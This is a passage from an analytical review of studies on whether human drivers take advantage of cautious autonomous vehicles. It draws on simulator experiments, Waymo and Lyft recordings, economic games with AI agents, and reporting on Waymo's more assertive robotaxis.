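The participants also wore caps that used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. A statistical model used four seconds of readings around each decision to identify whether the driver was turning in front of an AV or a human driver. It was correct 67.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The readings differed most in prefrontal areas that earlier research links to weighing up actions. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because caution could change how people weigh a decision as easily as greed could, and the AV also looked different, being yellow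 with nobody inside. Seven of the 12 drivers gave more direct evidence by saying that they preferred to turn in front of AVs, although this preference did not lead to a smaller critical gap.

### What drivers know about AVs

The 60 participants in TRL's British experiment were not in a hurry. TRL gave them a sheet explaining that AVs avoid risks and obey traffic laws, then had each cross the simulated give-way junction four times. AVs made up either 20% or 80% of the traffic, and their sensors sat either on a roof rack, which made them conspicuous, or directly on the roof. The average accepted gap was 4.62 seconds with 20% AVs and 4.42 seconds with 80%, a difference of less than 2 metres at 20 mph (p = 0.04).

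Drivers did not seek out the gaps in front of AVs, which suggests they were not exploiting the AVs. Among drivers who took a gap, 18% pulled out in front of an AV when AVs made up 20% of the traffic, and 82% did when AVs made up 80%, which is about what would happen if they ignored the type of car. The gaps they took in front of AVs were also no smaller than those in front of human-driven cars. TRL warns that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in gap size. When AVs were rare, only about ten drivers in each condition pulled out in front of one.

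A stream of mostly AVs may have made drivers more relaxed about the traffic as a whole. But TRL ran dozens of statistical tests, and with that many, at least one p-value as low as 0.04 is likely by chance.

The comments TRL collected afterwards fit the German results better than its gap measurements do. One woman said she had been looking for self-driving vehicles because she felt she could pull out into a smaller gap in front of them. A 35-year-old man said that if he had been in a rush, he would rather have pulled out in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. But most participants said they had judged only the gap and the speed of the traffic, and some had not noticed which kind of car was coming until they were moving.

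TRL also tested overtaking. Participants followed a slow car on a dual carriageway while two other cars approached in the overtaking lane, and could pull out between those two or wait for both to pass. They pulled out in 9 of 120 drives when the second car had a human driver, in 15 of 120 when it was an AV with the less obvious sensor, and in 21 of 120 when it was an AV with the conspicuous one. This is the order we would expect if drivers exploited the AVs' caution, but TRL considered the numbers too small to test, and four people made 19 of the 45 manoeuvres. One of the four pulled out in front of every AV and no human-driven car. He said that the AVs "dropped back when you pull out". They did, but the human-driven cars were programmed to do the same.

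That man was responding to the label on the car. The junction task showed no effect of recognisability on gap size, but it was a poor test because most participants said the AVs were easy to identify. A better test would compare marked AVs with AVs that nobody could tell apart from other cars. Fuest and colleagues came closer to this in a 2020 simulated motorway study, and saw no difference in how people drove when AVs were clearly marked.

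Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested the effect of labelling a car as self-driving on a real road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Eighteen men waited in their own cars at the roadside while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. The Prius looked like an ordinary car in some runs, and in others had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. The same professional driver drove it every time, keeping his hands low on the wheel when pretending the car drove itself.

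For safety, nobody pulled out. Each man held up a hand and lowered it at the last moment when he would still have merged, and the time left before the Prius arrived was his critical gap. These gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius was presented as an AV (p = 0.001). Before the last three AV runs, the researchers gave a note to 17 of the 18 men (one did not get a note because of a technical problem). One version said that the car avoided risks, detected everything around it and accurately predicted what other road users would do. The other warned that the car could miss things and that this sometimes led to unsafe situations.

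| Average critical gap for the "AV" | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring note (9 men) | 8.82 seconds | 7.59 seconds |
| Warning note (8 men) | 6.72 seconds | 6.54 seconds |

The reassuring note seems to have shortened gaps by about 14 metres at 40 km/h, while the warning had no significant effect. But the two groups' gaps already differed by 2.1 seconds before they read anything, which is more than either group changed afterwards. The men who received the reassuring note started with longer gaps, so they had more room to shorten them. All of them had also seen the Prius pass several times by then, so some of the change could come from practice.

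A hand signal is also a weak substitute for pulling out, because it saves no time and risks no crash. This may be why the gaps were so much longer than in the simulators. The gaps were also defined slightly differently, as the time until a single car arrives, whereas TRL and Unni and colleagues measured the space between two cars in a stream.

Later in each run, the Prius slowed down and the participants actually overtook it. They pulled back in closer to it when it was posing as an AV. The gap averaged 1.3 seconds in AV runs after the reassuring note, compared with 1.7 seconds in AV runs without a note. Participants did not follow the supposed AV any more closely than the ordinary car. Soni and colleagues point out that drivers rely on the AV's reactions when they are in front of it but on their own when they are behind it.

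This pattern suggests that the men trusted the AV's brakes rather than exploited its tendency to yield. After overtaking, they had no competition for the place in front of the Prius and gained nothing by returning to the lane sooner. If the same trust carries over to a contested merge, the AV would still lose some room.

The Dutch results may also depend on having a man behind the wheel. Participants said they felt safe because somebody in the Prius could take over if the technology failed, which may explain why the warning had so little effect. In a robotaxi there is nobody to take over. The participants were also all men, and most worked in science, technology or engineering, so they may have trusted AVs more than other drivers would.

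People who distrust AVs may give them more room. Soni and colleagues describe a field test in China by Zhao and colleagues (2020) with ten drivers. Those who believed in AVs followed one more closely than they followed a human-driven car, sceptics kept further back from the AV, and neutral drivers made no distinction. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, found signs of similar caution in Wuhan, where driverless taxis operate commercially. In a September 2023 survey, 194 drivers rated how likely they were to push ahead in various situations, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average score was lower for AVs in four of the five situations that allowed a comparison, and the same in the fifth. Where a road narrowed, for instance, the score for changing lanes was 3.46 with an AV and 3.65 with a human driver.

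These differences are tiny and hard to interpret because of how He and colleagues calculated the scores. The averages leave out everyone who answered 1 or 2, so a driver who would never push in front of an AV does not lower the AV's score. They report a p-value of 0.043, but the test statistic (t = 3.37) gives that value only if the test compared about four pairs of averages rather than the answers of 194 people. The survey does suggest that distrust is common even where people can see robotaxis on the street. About 80% of the drivers, pedestrians and cyclists who answered said they would feel safer with a human handling an emergency.

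### Driving style

TRL's participants were 48 years old on average and described themselves as patient and careful, which may be one reason why so few of them took risks in front of either kind of vehicle. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) examined driving style directly, using a questionnaire about aggressive driving to recruit 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers. Because the pandemic ruled out in-person simulator sessions, participants watched recorded drives online and said what they would do. In four scenes, the video stopped just before it was clear what the other vehicle would do. One scene asked whether they would turn left in front of an oncoming vehicle or wait for it to pass. Everyone judged the scenes once with an AV and once with a human driver, and knew in advance which one they would face.

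Among the aggressive drivers, the odds of choosing to push ahead were 2.64 times as high with an AV as with a human driver (p = 0.04). An aggressive driver who would push ahead of a human half the time would therefore push ahead of an AV about 73% of the time. Ma and Zhang found no significant difference among the moderate or defensive drivers, and concluded that aggressive drivers are more likely to take advantage of AVs.

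The data support that conclusion only weakly. A significant result in one group and none in the other two does not establish that the groups differ, because with only 12 people answering four questions in each group, a result can reach or miss significance by chance. Ma and Zhang also tested directly whether driving style changed the effect of facing an AV, and found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.34). Across all 36 drivers, the type of vehicle had no significant effect either (p = 0.19).

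Driving style had a much clearer effect. Compared with defensive drivers, aggressive drivers had about 5 times the odds of pushing ahead of a human driver and about 16 times the odds of pushing ahead of an AV. An aggressive driver who takes an AV's turn would therefore often have tried to do the same to a human driver.

Driving style may also help explain why the junction experiments disagree. If only a minority of drivers exploit AVs, a sample of 17 or 18 people might include several of them or none, and in a sample of 60 mostly careful drivers, they would barely change the average. A deadline could then matter because it makes usually patient drivers briefly behave like aggressive ones. None of the experiments tested this, since Trende and colleagues did not sort their drivers by style and Ma and Zhang did not put theirs under time pressure.

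### When the cars really do drive differently

Before the scenes about pushing ahead, Ma and Zhang's participants watched six scenes in which they followed another car. The AVs in these scenes drove more cautiously than the human-driven cars, for example by slowing down more often. The odds of wanting to do something other than follow, such as overtake, change lanes or honk, were 4.64 times as high behind an AV. This effect was much larger than the one for taking advantage of AVs, but a human who drove the same way might have annoyed people just as much, since people can be impatient with a slow car whatever they believe AVs will do.

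An experiment by researchers from the Swedish road research institute VTI and Chalmers University of Technology has the same complication. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022) had 18 people drive on a simulated three-lane motorway, once with only AVs around them and once with only human-driven cars. They programmed the AVs to keep longer gaps and change lanes less often than the human-driven cars. When participants joined from an on-ramp, their average time gap to the car ahead was 2.3 seconds among human-driven cars and 1.3 seconds among AVs. When they started on the motorway itself, the average was 3.0 seconds among human-driven cars and 3.5 seconds among AVs.

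The one-second drop in the gap on the on-ramp is weaker evidence than it looks that people squeeze in among AVs. Aramrattana and colleagues measured the distance to the car in front, so the figure does not show how much room participants left for the AV behind them. The researchers also suggest a simpler cause for the drop. The AVs tended to bunch together in the right-hand lane at a slow, steady speed, which may have forced participants to merge between them instead of waiting for a larger space. The human-driven cars tended to use the faster lanes and left more room beside the ramp.

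Some drivers kept closer to the car ahead when it was an AV and others kept further back, both on the ramp and on the motorway. The ramp drives lasted only about a minute, which gave drivers little time to learn how the AVs behaved. The experiment is useful evidence that cautious AVs change the traffic around them, but it can't separate the effect of their driving from that of people's beliefs about them.

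### Guilt and economic games

In a driving experiment, someone who pulls out in front of an AV may be trusting its sensors, running late or taking advantage of it. Economists' games can isolate the last motive. *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), an LMU Munich press release about a study by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, describes nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Participants played games for money with either another person or an AI agent. They expected the AI to cooperate as often as a person would, but they were less willing to cooperate with it than with a person, and reported little guilt about this.

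The clearest example is the Trust game, which Karpus, Shirai and colleagues used again in Japan for *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025). The first player can either end the game with 30 points for each player or trust the second player to decide the outcome. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. By then the second player knows that the first has cooperated and can't take advantage of them, so only conscience would stop them from taking the extra 30 points, which were worth ¥60 in the Japanese version.

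The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 from their earlier experiments in the United States. Some played the Trust game and others the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each gains by being selfish whatever the other does. Americans cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with people, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. Americans also felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine, whereas people in Japan felt much the same about exploiting either.

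Before collecting the data, Karpus and colleagues registered the prediction that Japanese participants would exploit AI agents too, though perhaps less than Americans did. The prediction failed, which makes the finding more credible in one respect, because the researchers had expected a different result. But two countries are too few to establish why people differ. The researchers mention Japan's traditions of attributing souls to objects as a possible reason, but also cite evidence that people in Japan see robots less favourably than people in some Western countries do.

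Wider research on games is consistent with the American results. *The art of compensation*, a paper on mixed groups of people and AI agents, cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players. The review concluded that people become more selfish when some of the other players are artificial, and that they try to exploit the artificial players. The paper also describes an experiment in which people cheated more against machines than against other people.

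How much of this applies to driving depends on the situation. The second player in the Trust game is in much the same position as a driver at a four-way stop facing an AV that has already stopped and is plainly waiting. Going carries little danger, so the main restraint is a feeling that it would be unfair. If people feel less guilty towards machines, this restraint weakens, and an AV that waits will lose turns that a human driver doing the same would keep. The players in the experiments were strangers who never met, as most drivers are.

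Karpus and colleagues compare their games to two cars meeting where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road, but the comparison works less well when a crash is possible. In their example, the drivers can pass each other comfortably if both slow down, and have to stop and sort it out if both push on. Pushing on is therefore the selfish choice whatever the other driver does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At higher speeds, two drivers who both push on will collide, as in the game of chicken, so fear can restrain even a driver who feels no guilt.

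An AI agent in an online game also has no passengers and no drivers waiting behind it. On a real road, the presence of either may restrain people. LMU Munich's press release opens with an empty self-driving car, the case most like the experiments.

Karpus asks in the press release whether a polite self-driving car should become "less polite and more aggressive" if people will not let it join from a side road. The games help only a little with that question, because each participant played once and the AI had no chance to respond. They do suggest that people in different countries could treat the same software differently. If guilt matters on the road as it does in the games, drivers should cut in front of an AV that waits its turn more often in an American city than in a Japanese one, at least at low speeds. A simulator study with the same junction and instructions in both countries could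 test this directly.

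## What recordings of real traffic show

AV sensors record how people drive on public roads where, unlike in the experiments, a misjudged gap can end in a real crash. But nobody controls the conditions. An AV may differ from the cars around it in its speed, the space it leaves and the streets it uses, and any of these differences can change how people drive near it.

Most of this research relies on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo first released in 2021. The company's cars scanned their surroundings with lasers and cameras, and its software used the readings to track the position, size, heading and speed of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in range, ten times a second. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset holds 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, or about 570 hours. The clips come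 from six American cities, including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

Each clip shows both the Waymo and the human-driven cars near it. Researchers can therefore compare the gaps when people cut in ahead of the Waymo with the gaps when people cut in ahead of another human driver in the same traffic. This is fairer than comparing AVs in one city with human drivers in another.

### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

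Alhuraish and colleagues made this comparison using 25,906 clips, each 9.1 seconds long, in which the Waymo stayed at or above 18 km/h for at least five seconds. A program searched for cars that moved over from the next lane and ended up ahead of another vehicle. It measured the gap between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the vehicle behind when the first car crossed into the lane.

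| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Chance alone would almost never produce a difference this large in so many cut-ins, but the gaps in the two groups overlap heavily. In a random pair with one cut-in of each kind, the one in front of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time.

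The gaps are short in seconds too. The typical car that cut in on a Waymo was doing 51.7 km/h, 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo. At roughly 45 km/h, the Waymo would have covered the gap in 0.6 seconds. Human drivers who had someone cut in on them were doing about 34 km/h, which makes their gap about 1.0 second. Most of that difference comes from speed. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases in which the car behind was doing 40 to 65 km/h, the difference in metres barely changed, but at the middle of that range the gaps are about 0.5 seconds for Waymos and 0.6 seconds for human drivers, a difference of only about a tenth of a second.

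Gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous ones, were less common in front of the Waymo. This fits poorly with the idea that people exploit it, because a driver who was sure the car would brake could cut into almost any space. The pattern looks more like the result of the German experiment by Unni and colleagues, in which people did not accept smaller gaps in front of AVs but were more consistent about which ones they took. But it may have nothing to do with the drivers who cut in. All the Waymos ran much the same software, while the human drivers behind the other gaps ranged from tailgaters to people who kept well back, so the gaps in front of them would vary more anyway.

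In the 706 cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues analysed, the typical driver was going faster than the Waymo while moving in ahead of it, and so was pulling away. The gap was closing in only 61 of them. A gap of 7.58 metres that opens at 6.9 km/h grows to 9.5 metres after one second and 11.4 after two. These figures are evidence against the researchers' view that the speeds are a sign of exploitation, which rests on their claim that drivers approach the AV at a higher closing speed and so must expect it to make room. The cut-in they reconstruct as representative, in which the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds, is one of the 61 with a closing gap.

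People who cut in on human drivers were also pulling away, but by only 3.8 km/h. A driver who is pulling away faster can safely move in sooner, which could explain some of the difference in gaps. The check at similar speeds does not rule this out, because it matched the speed of the car behind, not the difference in speed between the two cars. Many of the drivers who cut in on Waymos may simply have been moving back in after overtaking a slower car. The men in the Dutch experiment by Soni and colleagues also pulled in closer after overtaking a supposed AV, when doing so gained them no place in traffic.

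The space an AV leaves ahead of itself is a further complication. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared how Waymo's cars and human drivers follow the vehicle in front, and according to a later review, it found significantly longer headways for the AVs. Suppose an AV always keeps 22 metres from the car ahead, while half of human drivers keep 10 metres and the other half keep 30. Suppose also that drivers changing lanes ignore gaps under 15 metres and move into the middle of longer ones. A 4.5-metre car that cuts in will then be 8.75 metres ahead of the AV but 12.75 metres ahead of a human driver, even though everyone who cuts in follows the same rule. The human drivers who keep 10 metres are missing from the comparison because nobody cuts in front of them.

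With different numbers, the same effect could make the AV's gaps look larger. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the AV's longer following gap may create the pattern, but they do not report the size of the whole space each driver entered, so readers cannot work out how much the longer gap matters. They recommend that AVs keep 2 metres of extra room on highways, which would lead to more cut-ins if the extra room attracts them.

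How often people cut in would be a more direct measure of exploitation than how closely they do it. The program found 4.5 times as many cut-ins in front of human drivers as in front of Waymos. Alhuraish and colleagues attribute this partly to the AV's long gap offering fewer opportunities, but a long gap should offer more. The more likely reason is that each clip contains one Waymo and often many other cars. Without a count of those cars, we can't tell whether people cut in front of the Waymo more often than in front of the average human driver.

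Some of the measurements also look wrong. The median smallest distance in front of the Waymo during the manoeuvre is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the 7.58 metres at entry, even though entry is part of the manoeuvre. The difference is about one car length, so the program may have measured the smallest distance between the centres of the cars. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, while a study of the same dataset with a broader definition found an average of around four seconds. The headline result could still be right despite both problems, but somebody needs to repeat the analysis with another detector.

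Gaps in recordings look the same whether drivers are exploiting an AV's caution or justifiably trusting its brakes, but a software update could help to separate the two. Suppose a company made its cars less likely to give way in a merge without changing the sensors or brakes. Drivers who had relied on the brakes would accept the same gaps as before, because the car would still stop to avoid a crash. Drivers who had relied on the car giving way would leave more room once they noticed the change. Researchers could also look separately at cut-ins where both cars wanted the same place. Exploitation can shorten gaps only in those cut-ins, but trust in the brakes should shorten them even when the lane is empty.

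### Gentle and sharp lane changes

Chung and colleagues studied how human drivers change lanes rather than how much room they leave. They took 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's clips. In 5,397 of these, a human driver moved in front of another human driver. In 1,706, a human driver moved in front of a Waymo, and in 533, a Waymo moved in front of a human driver.

A clustering algorithm, which groups cases with similar measurements, split the cars changing lanes into two sets by ten features of the manoeuvre, such as its duration and angle. Lane changes in the first set took 3.6 seconds on average and gained the driver 1.4 metres per second. Those in the second took 4.6 seconds and gained nothing. Chung and colleagues labelled the sharper set "defective", from the game theorists' word for refusing to cooperate, and the gentler set "cooperative". They split the cars behind in the same way, according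 to how much these sped up or braked. Their counts give the following shares of cooperative behaviour:

| | Person dealing with a person | Person dealing with a Waymo | Waymo dealing with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 56.9% | 61.4% | 69.0% |
| Car behind | 25.5% | 32.5% | 33.1% |

Human drivers were a little more cooperative towards Waymos than towards each other, both when they changed lanes in front of a Waymo and when a Waymo changed lanes in front of them. If drivers were exploiting the cars' caution, we would expect the opposite. The differences are too large to attribute to chance if each lane change counts as a separate observation, but nobody has adjusted them for speed or traffic.

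The labels are rough, however. The average "cooperative" car behind ended up 5 metres per second (18 km/h) slower, which suggests a red light or a queue more than courtesy. The ten features for the car changing lanes also don't include the gap it left behind, so a driver who moved smoothly into a tight space in front of a Waymo would probably count as cooperative. Alhuraish and colleagues could therefore be right that people leave less room in front of the AV, even though they change lanes more gently there.

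Chung and colleagues then worked backwards from behaviour to payoffs, to find out what game the drivers were playing. In their model, a driver usually chooses whatever has the higher payoff, given what the other driver will probably do, but not always. The probability of cooperating is

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(u_C − u_D)))

where u_C and u_D are the payoffs the driver expects from cooperating and defecting, and λ is how reliably the driver picks the better one. With λ at zero the choice is a coin toss. The payoffs depend on eleven measurements from just before the lane change, including the speeds and the gaps ahead and behind, and a computer searched for the payoffs that made the observed choices most likely.

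The next step was to look for social dilemmas, situations in which both drivers do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but at least one has a reason not to cooperate. The reason can be greed, if a driver does better by defecting against a cooperative driver than by cooperating too. It can also be fear, if being the only one to cooperate is worse than both defecting. A Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, Chicken has only greed, and a Stag Hunt has only fear. The Stag Hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. Both do best if they hunt the stag together, but a hunter who goes after it while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Similarly, a driver who would happily merge gently might force his way in because he expects the car behind to close the gap.

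About 4% of the lane changes were social dilemmas for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind. Nearly all of these were Stag Hunts or Prisoner's Dilemmas. Chicken occurred 4 times for the car changing lanes and 54 times for the car behind.

This is less damaging to the chicken model than it sounds. In the 2,476 lane changes where Chung and colleagues found both sides "defecting", one driver merely changed lanes briskly in front of another who did not slow much, which is nothing like a crash. The researchers also included only completed lane changes. They left out attempts in which a driver started to move over, saw the car behind accelerate and gave up, which is where a game of chicken is most likely to happen.

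The model also has limited accuracy in predicting what individual drivers do. When Chung and colleagues tested it on lane changes that were not in its training data, it correctly predicted both cars' behaviour around 53% of the time. Always guessing the most common combination of behaviours would have been right 40% of the time.

Finally, they simulated repeated encounters by placing 400 vehicles on a grid, each of which either always cooperated or always defected. At every step, the vehicles played a game against their neighbours, with payoffs taken from a randomly chosen real lane change, and could then copy a neighbour of their own type that was doing better. Cooperation rose whether AVs made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the vehicles. Real traffic is different, because drivers cannot see how well a stranger's habits are working, and an AV drives as its company decides rather than copying the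 car next to it. The dataset also has no lane changes between two AVs, so the researchers had to assume that an AV gets the same payoffs from another AV as from a person.

Because Waymo's data contains inaccuracies, Chung and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of a method rather than a finding about drivers.

### Turns at stop signs

For *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,600 encounters at four-way stops and similar junctions from Waymo's and Lyft's recordings. Lyft's recordings came from 20 test cars in Palo Alto, California.

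Rahmani and colleagues calculated which car would reach the crossing point first at each moment of the approach if neither changed speed. A human driver who was on course to arrive second but still went first may have sped up to take the AV's place. This was more common with Lyft's cars than with Waymo's. The researchers conclude that people took advantage of the Lyft cars more often, perhaps because these drove more cautiously. Lyft's cars reached the crossing point an average of 7.4 seconds after a person had crossed in front of them, compared with 4.7 seconds for human drivers in the same recordings. Waymo's cars took 5.3 seconds, and the human drivers near them took 4.1.

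Both companies' cars had conspicuous sensors on the roof, so a driver who reacted only to the sight of an AV would have treated them alike. The difference between the companies' results may therefore mean that the way an AV drives matters as well as what people know about it, as the merging model in which drivers respond to perceived risk would predict. But the evidence is weak, because Waymo's clips come from six cities and Lyft's from one. The difference is also smaller than the paper's significance tests make it appear. For cars crossing each other's paths, the largest gap between cases where the person went first and cases where the AV did was 18 percentage points for Lyft and 13 for Waymo. Only Lyft's was statistically significant, which must be partly because the Lyft test had more data.

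A hesitant car could produce the same numbers even if nobody exploited it. If a Lyft car was on course to arrive first and then slowed down for no clear reason, the other driver would end up first without speeding up, much like the cyclist who waited for a Google car that would not go. The calculation also doesn't account for whose turn it was. Rahmani and colleagues have weak grounds for describing Waymo's cars as less often "bullied" because they had to brake less. When a person crossed first, a Lyft car needed to slow at no more than 0.65 metres per second squared on average, and a Waymo at 0.39. Human drivers in the Lyft recordings needed 0.61. All of these rates are gentle enough that lifting off the accelerator would roughly achieve them.

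### Following an AV

Several studies have found that people drive closer behind AVs than behind human drivers. In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with an automated Chevrolet Bolt from Texas A&M University. According to Rahmani and colleagues' summary, people felt more comfortable following the AV and kept shorter headways. In *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, Zhang and Talebpour (2023) reexamined data on people following AVs and found that the distance between the cars best captured the change in their driving.

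Recordings of ordinary traffic are consistent with these findings. In a 2022 study of Waymo's data, Wen, Cui and Jian found that drivers behind an AV kept shorter headways, drove more steadily and had longer times to collision. Alhuraish and colleagues cite this study as evidence of less steady driving, which seems to be a mistake. In a follow-up, *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* (2023), Wen, Jian and He inferred from the recordings what drivers were trying to achieve, and found that their preferences behind an AV differed from those behind a person.

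Even if drivers do follow AVs more closely than other cars, that would be poor evidence of exploitation, because tailgating takes nothing from the AV. The driver behind may benefit from the AV's smooth driving, because a car that rarely brakes suddenly is safer to follow closely.

It is also unclear whether people changed how they drive at all. Using Lyft's recordings, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, found that three other factors contributed to the shorter headways: traffic situations differed when an AV was in front, AVs vary less from one another than human drivers do, and AVs accelerate and brake in their own way, to which anyone following would respond.

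In the driving-simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people spent less time close to the vehicle ahead when more of the traffic consisted of automated trucks. They were within 1.5 seconds of the vehicle ahead for 28.3% of the time they spent behind cars and 13.2% of the time behind trucks, and neither figure changed significantly as automated trucks became more common. The overall average fell because people were behind trucks more often. Average cut-in rates could differ for the same reason if the human drivers in the comparison include a different mix of vans, lorries and cars from the mix on the roads where the AV drives.

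### Old and smoothed data

Many of these studies use the same recordings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had recorded its own traffic. Even Lu, Tan and Zhang, who work in Beijing, used Waymo's American clips in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, so their results don't show how Chinese drivers behave.

To check the dataset against an independent source, Zhang and colleagues, including Chung, filmed driverless robotaxis in Phoenix and nearby Chandler in January 2023 from a helicopter 500 feet up. In seven cases, a robotaxi waiting behind a human-driven car set off at a green light with a headway of about 2 seconds, shorter than any of the 169 in Waymo's clips. The way the robotaxis changed lanes and slowed to a stop behind other cars also fell outside what the clips contain. The researchers conclude that the dataset has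 too few short headways and too little hard braking.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. It rests on 38 stops and 13 lane changes in one area, and Zhang and colleagues cannot tell how much of the difference comes from newer software, different streets or the way Waymo processes its data. The processing certainly matters, because Waymo's software estimates a vehicle's position at each moment from later readings as well as earlier ones. This smooths the vehicle's track and can erase brief, sharp braking.

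Smoothing affects cut-ins in front of AVs and human drivers alike, so it should distort the size of the gaps more than the difference between the two groups. But a Waymo presumably measures its own position much more accurately than the positions of other cars. The gap between two other cars therefore has more error than the gap between a Waymo and the car ahead, because two positions are uncertain instead of one. This extra error would spread out the measurements for human drivers, producing more gaps under 5 metres and more over 10 metres, which is the pattern in the table. Waymo publishes no error figures, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the pattern this explains.

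The clips also show only how Waymo's cars drove before 2021, because the company has since added maps, sensor data and traffic signals to the clips but no new driving. Few of the people who cut in on those cars can have encountered many AVs, and exploitation based on AVs' reputation would have had little time to develop.

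## What robotaxi fleets have experienced and changed

Waymo has changed how its cars handle contests with other road users since it made those recordings. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars, for years the most polite on San Francisco's roads, had recently become much pushier. In an NPR interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley said that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo always used to let the other car go first.

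This is an impression rather than a count, and it seems to conflict with what Google's engineers said in 2014, that their cars inched forward decisively at four-way stops. Perhaps inching forward rarely got the car through first in a tie, or perhaps the cars became more timid once they carried passengers with nobody at the wheel. The interview indicates that a Waymo that reaches the stop first is now more likely to go than it used to be, but not who goes first in a tie.

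### "Confidently assertive" driving

Outsiders had noticed the change by June 2025. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting how the cars drove, was seeing "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness from the vehicles", according to the news site SFist's summary of a ride he took with the San Francisco Chronicle. At crosswalks, for example, a Waymo would begin rolling when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as most human drivers do, although this is technically against the rules.

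If a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres per second has passed the car's lane and has two more 3.5-metre lanes to cross, a rolling start saves over 5 seconds compared with waiting for her to reach the kerb. The manoeuvre is safe as long as she keeps walking, but if she drops her keys and turns back, she will be walking towards a moving car.

Two Waymo managers gave different reasons for the new style. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that it could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. David Margines, the director of product management, argued that an assertive driver is more predictable because people expect cars to behave as human drivers would. SFist reported that Margines also said Waymo's data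 showed that driving more like humans had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

Neither manager said that other drivers were exploiting the cars. Bindley made the comparison to a nice guy tired of people taking advantage of him. A passive car can lose a lot of time in San Francisco waiting for gaps that rarely come and sitting behind delivery trucks, even if everyone treats it as they would a timid human driver. The change of style is therefore good evidence that deference was causing problems for Waymo, but weak evidence that exploitation was the problem.

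Waymo also has a commercial reason to want quicker trips. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If more assertive driving saved 30 seconds on each ride, it would free about 425 hours of driving a day, equivalent to 21 cars each driving for 20 hours. Ludwick's explanation could still be true, because a car that gets through a junction sooner also gets out of other people's way.

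### What residents saw

The people Bindley interviewed described several kinds of behaviour, only some of it assertive in the sense of taking a place that a driver is allowed to take. Marc Schreiber was crossing at a crosswalk when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. Jennifer Jeffries had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024. She used to avoid them for trips downtown, and was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She says they now go around obstacles and sometimes pass closer to other cars than a human driver would. Jeffries is probably the best witness to a change because she rode in the cars before and after it.

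At a multi-lane four-way stop in Pacific Heights, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. This probably delayed cross traffic very little, since those drivers had to wait for the other car anyway. The same Waymo then changed lanes without signalling, which is hard to reconcile with Margines's argument about predictability. Another resident had heard from a friend that a Waymo rolled through a stop sign, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

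The best-documented incident happened one night in September 2025 in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner were looking for impaired drivers and had been talking about how Waymos were starting to drive more like people. Then they saw one make a U-turn. The officers saw a sign prohibiting U-turns and turned on their lights, and the Waymo pulled over. A Waymo employee apologised through a speaker and promised to look into it. The officers could not write a ticket because California police had no way to cite a car without a driver.

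Two police officers saw the U-turn, so there is little doubt that it happened, but its cause is much less clear. The software may have missed the sign, or the car's map may have lacked it, and either could have happened under the old style of driving. Waymos have made similar mistakes when they were not competing with other drivers. For example, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a recall over cars driving into closed freeway lanes. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents, and Bindley told NPR that Waymo was clear it had not set out to make its cars bend the rules.

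### The double yellow line

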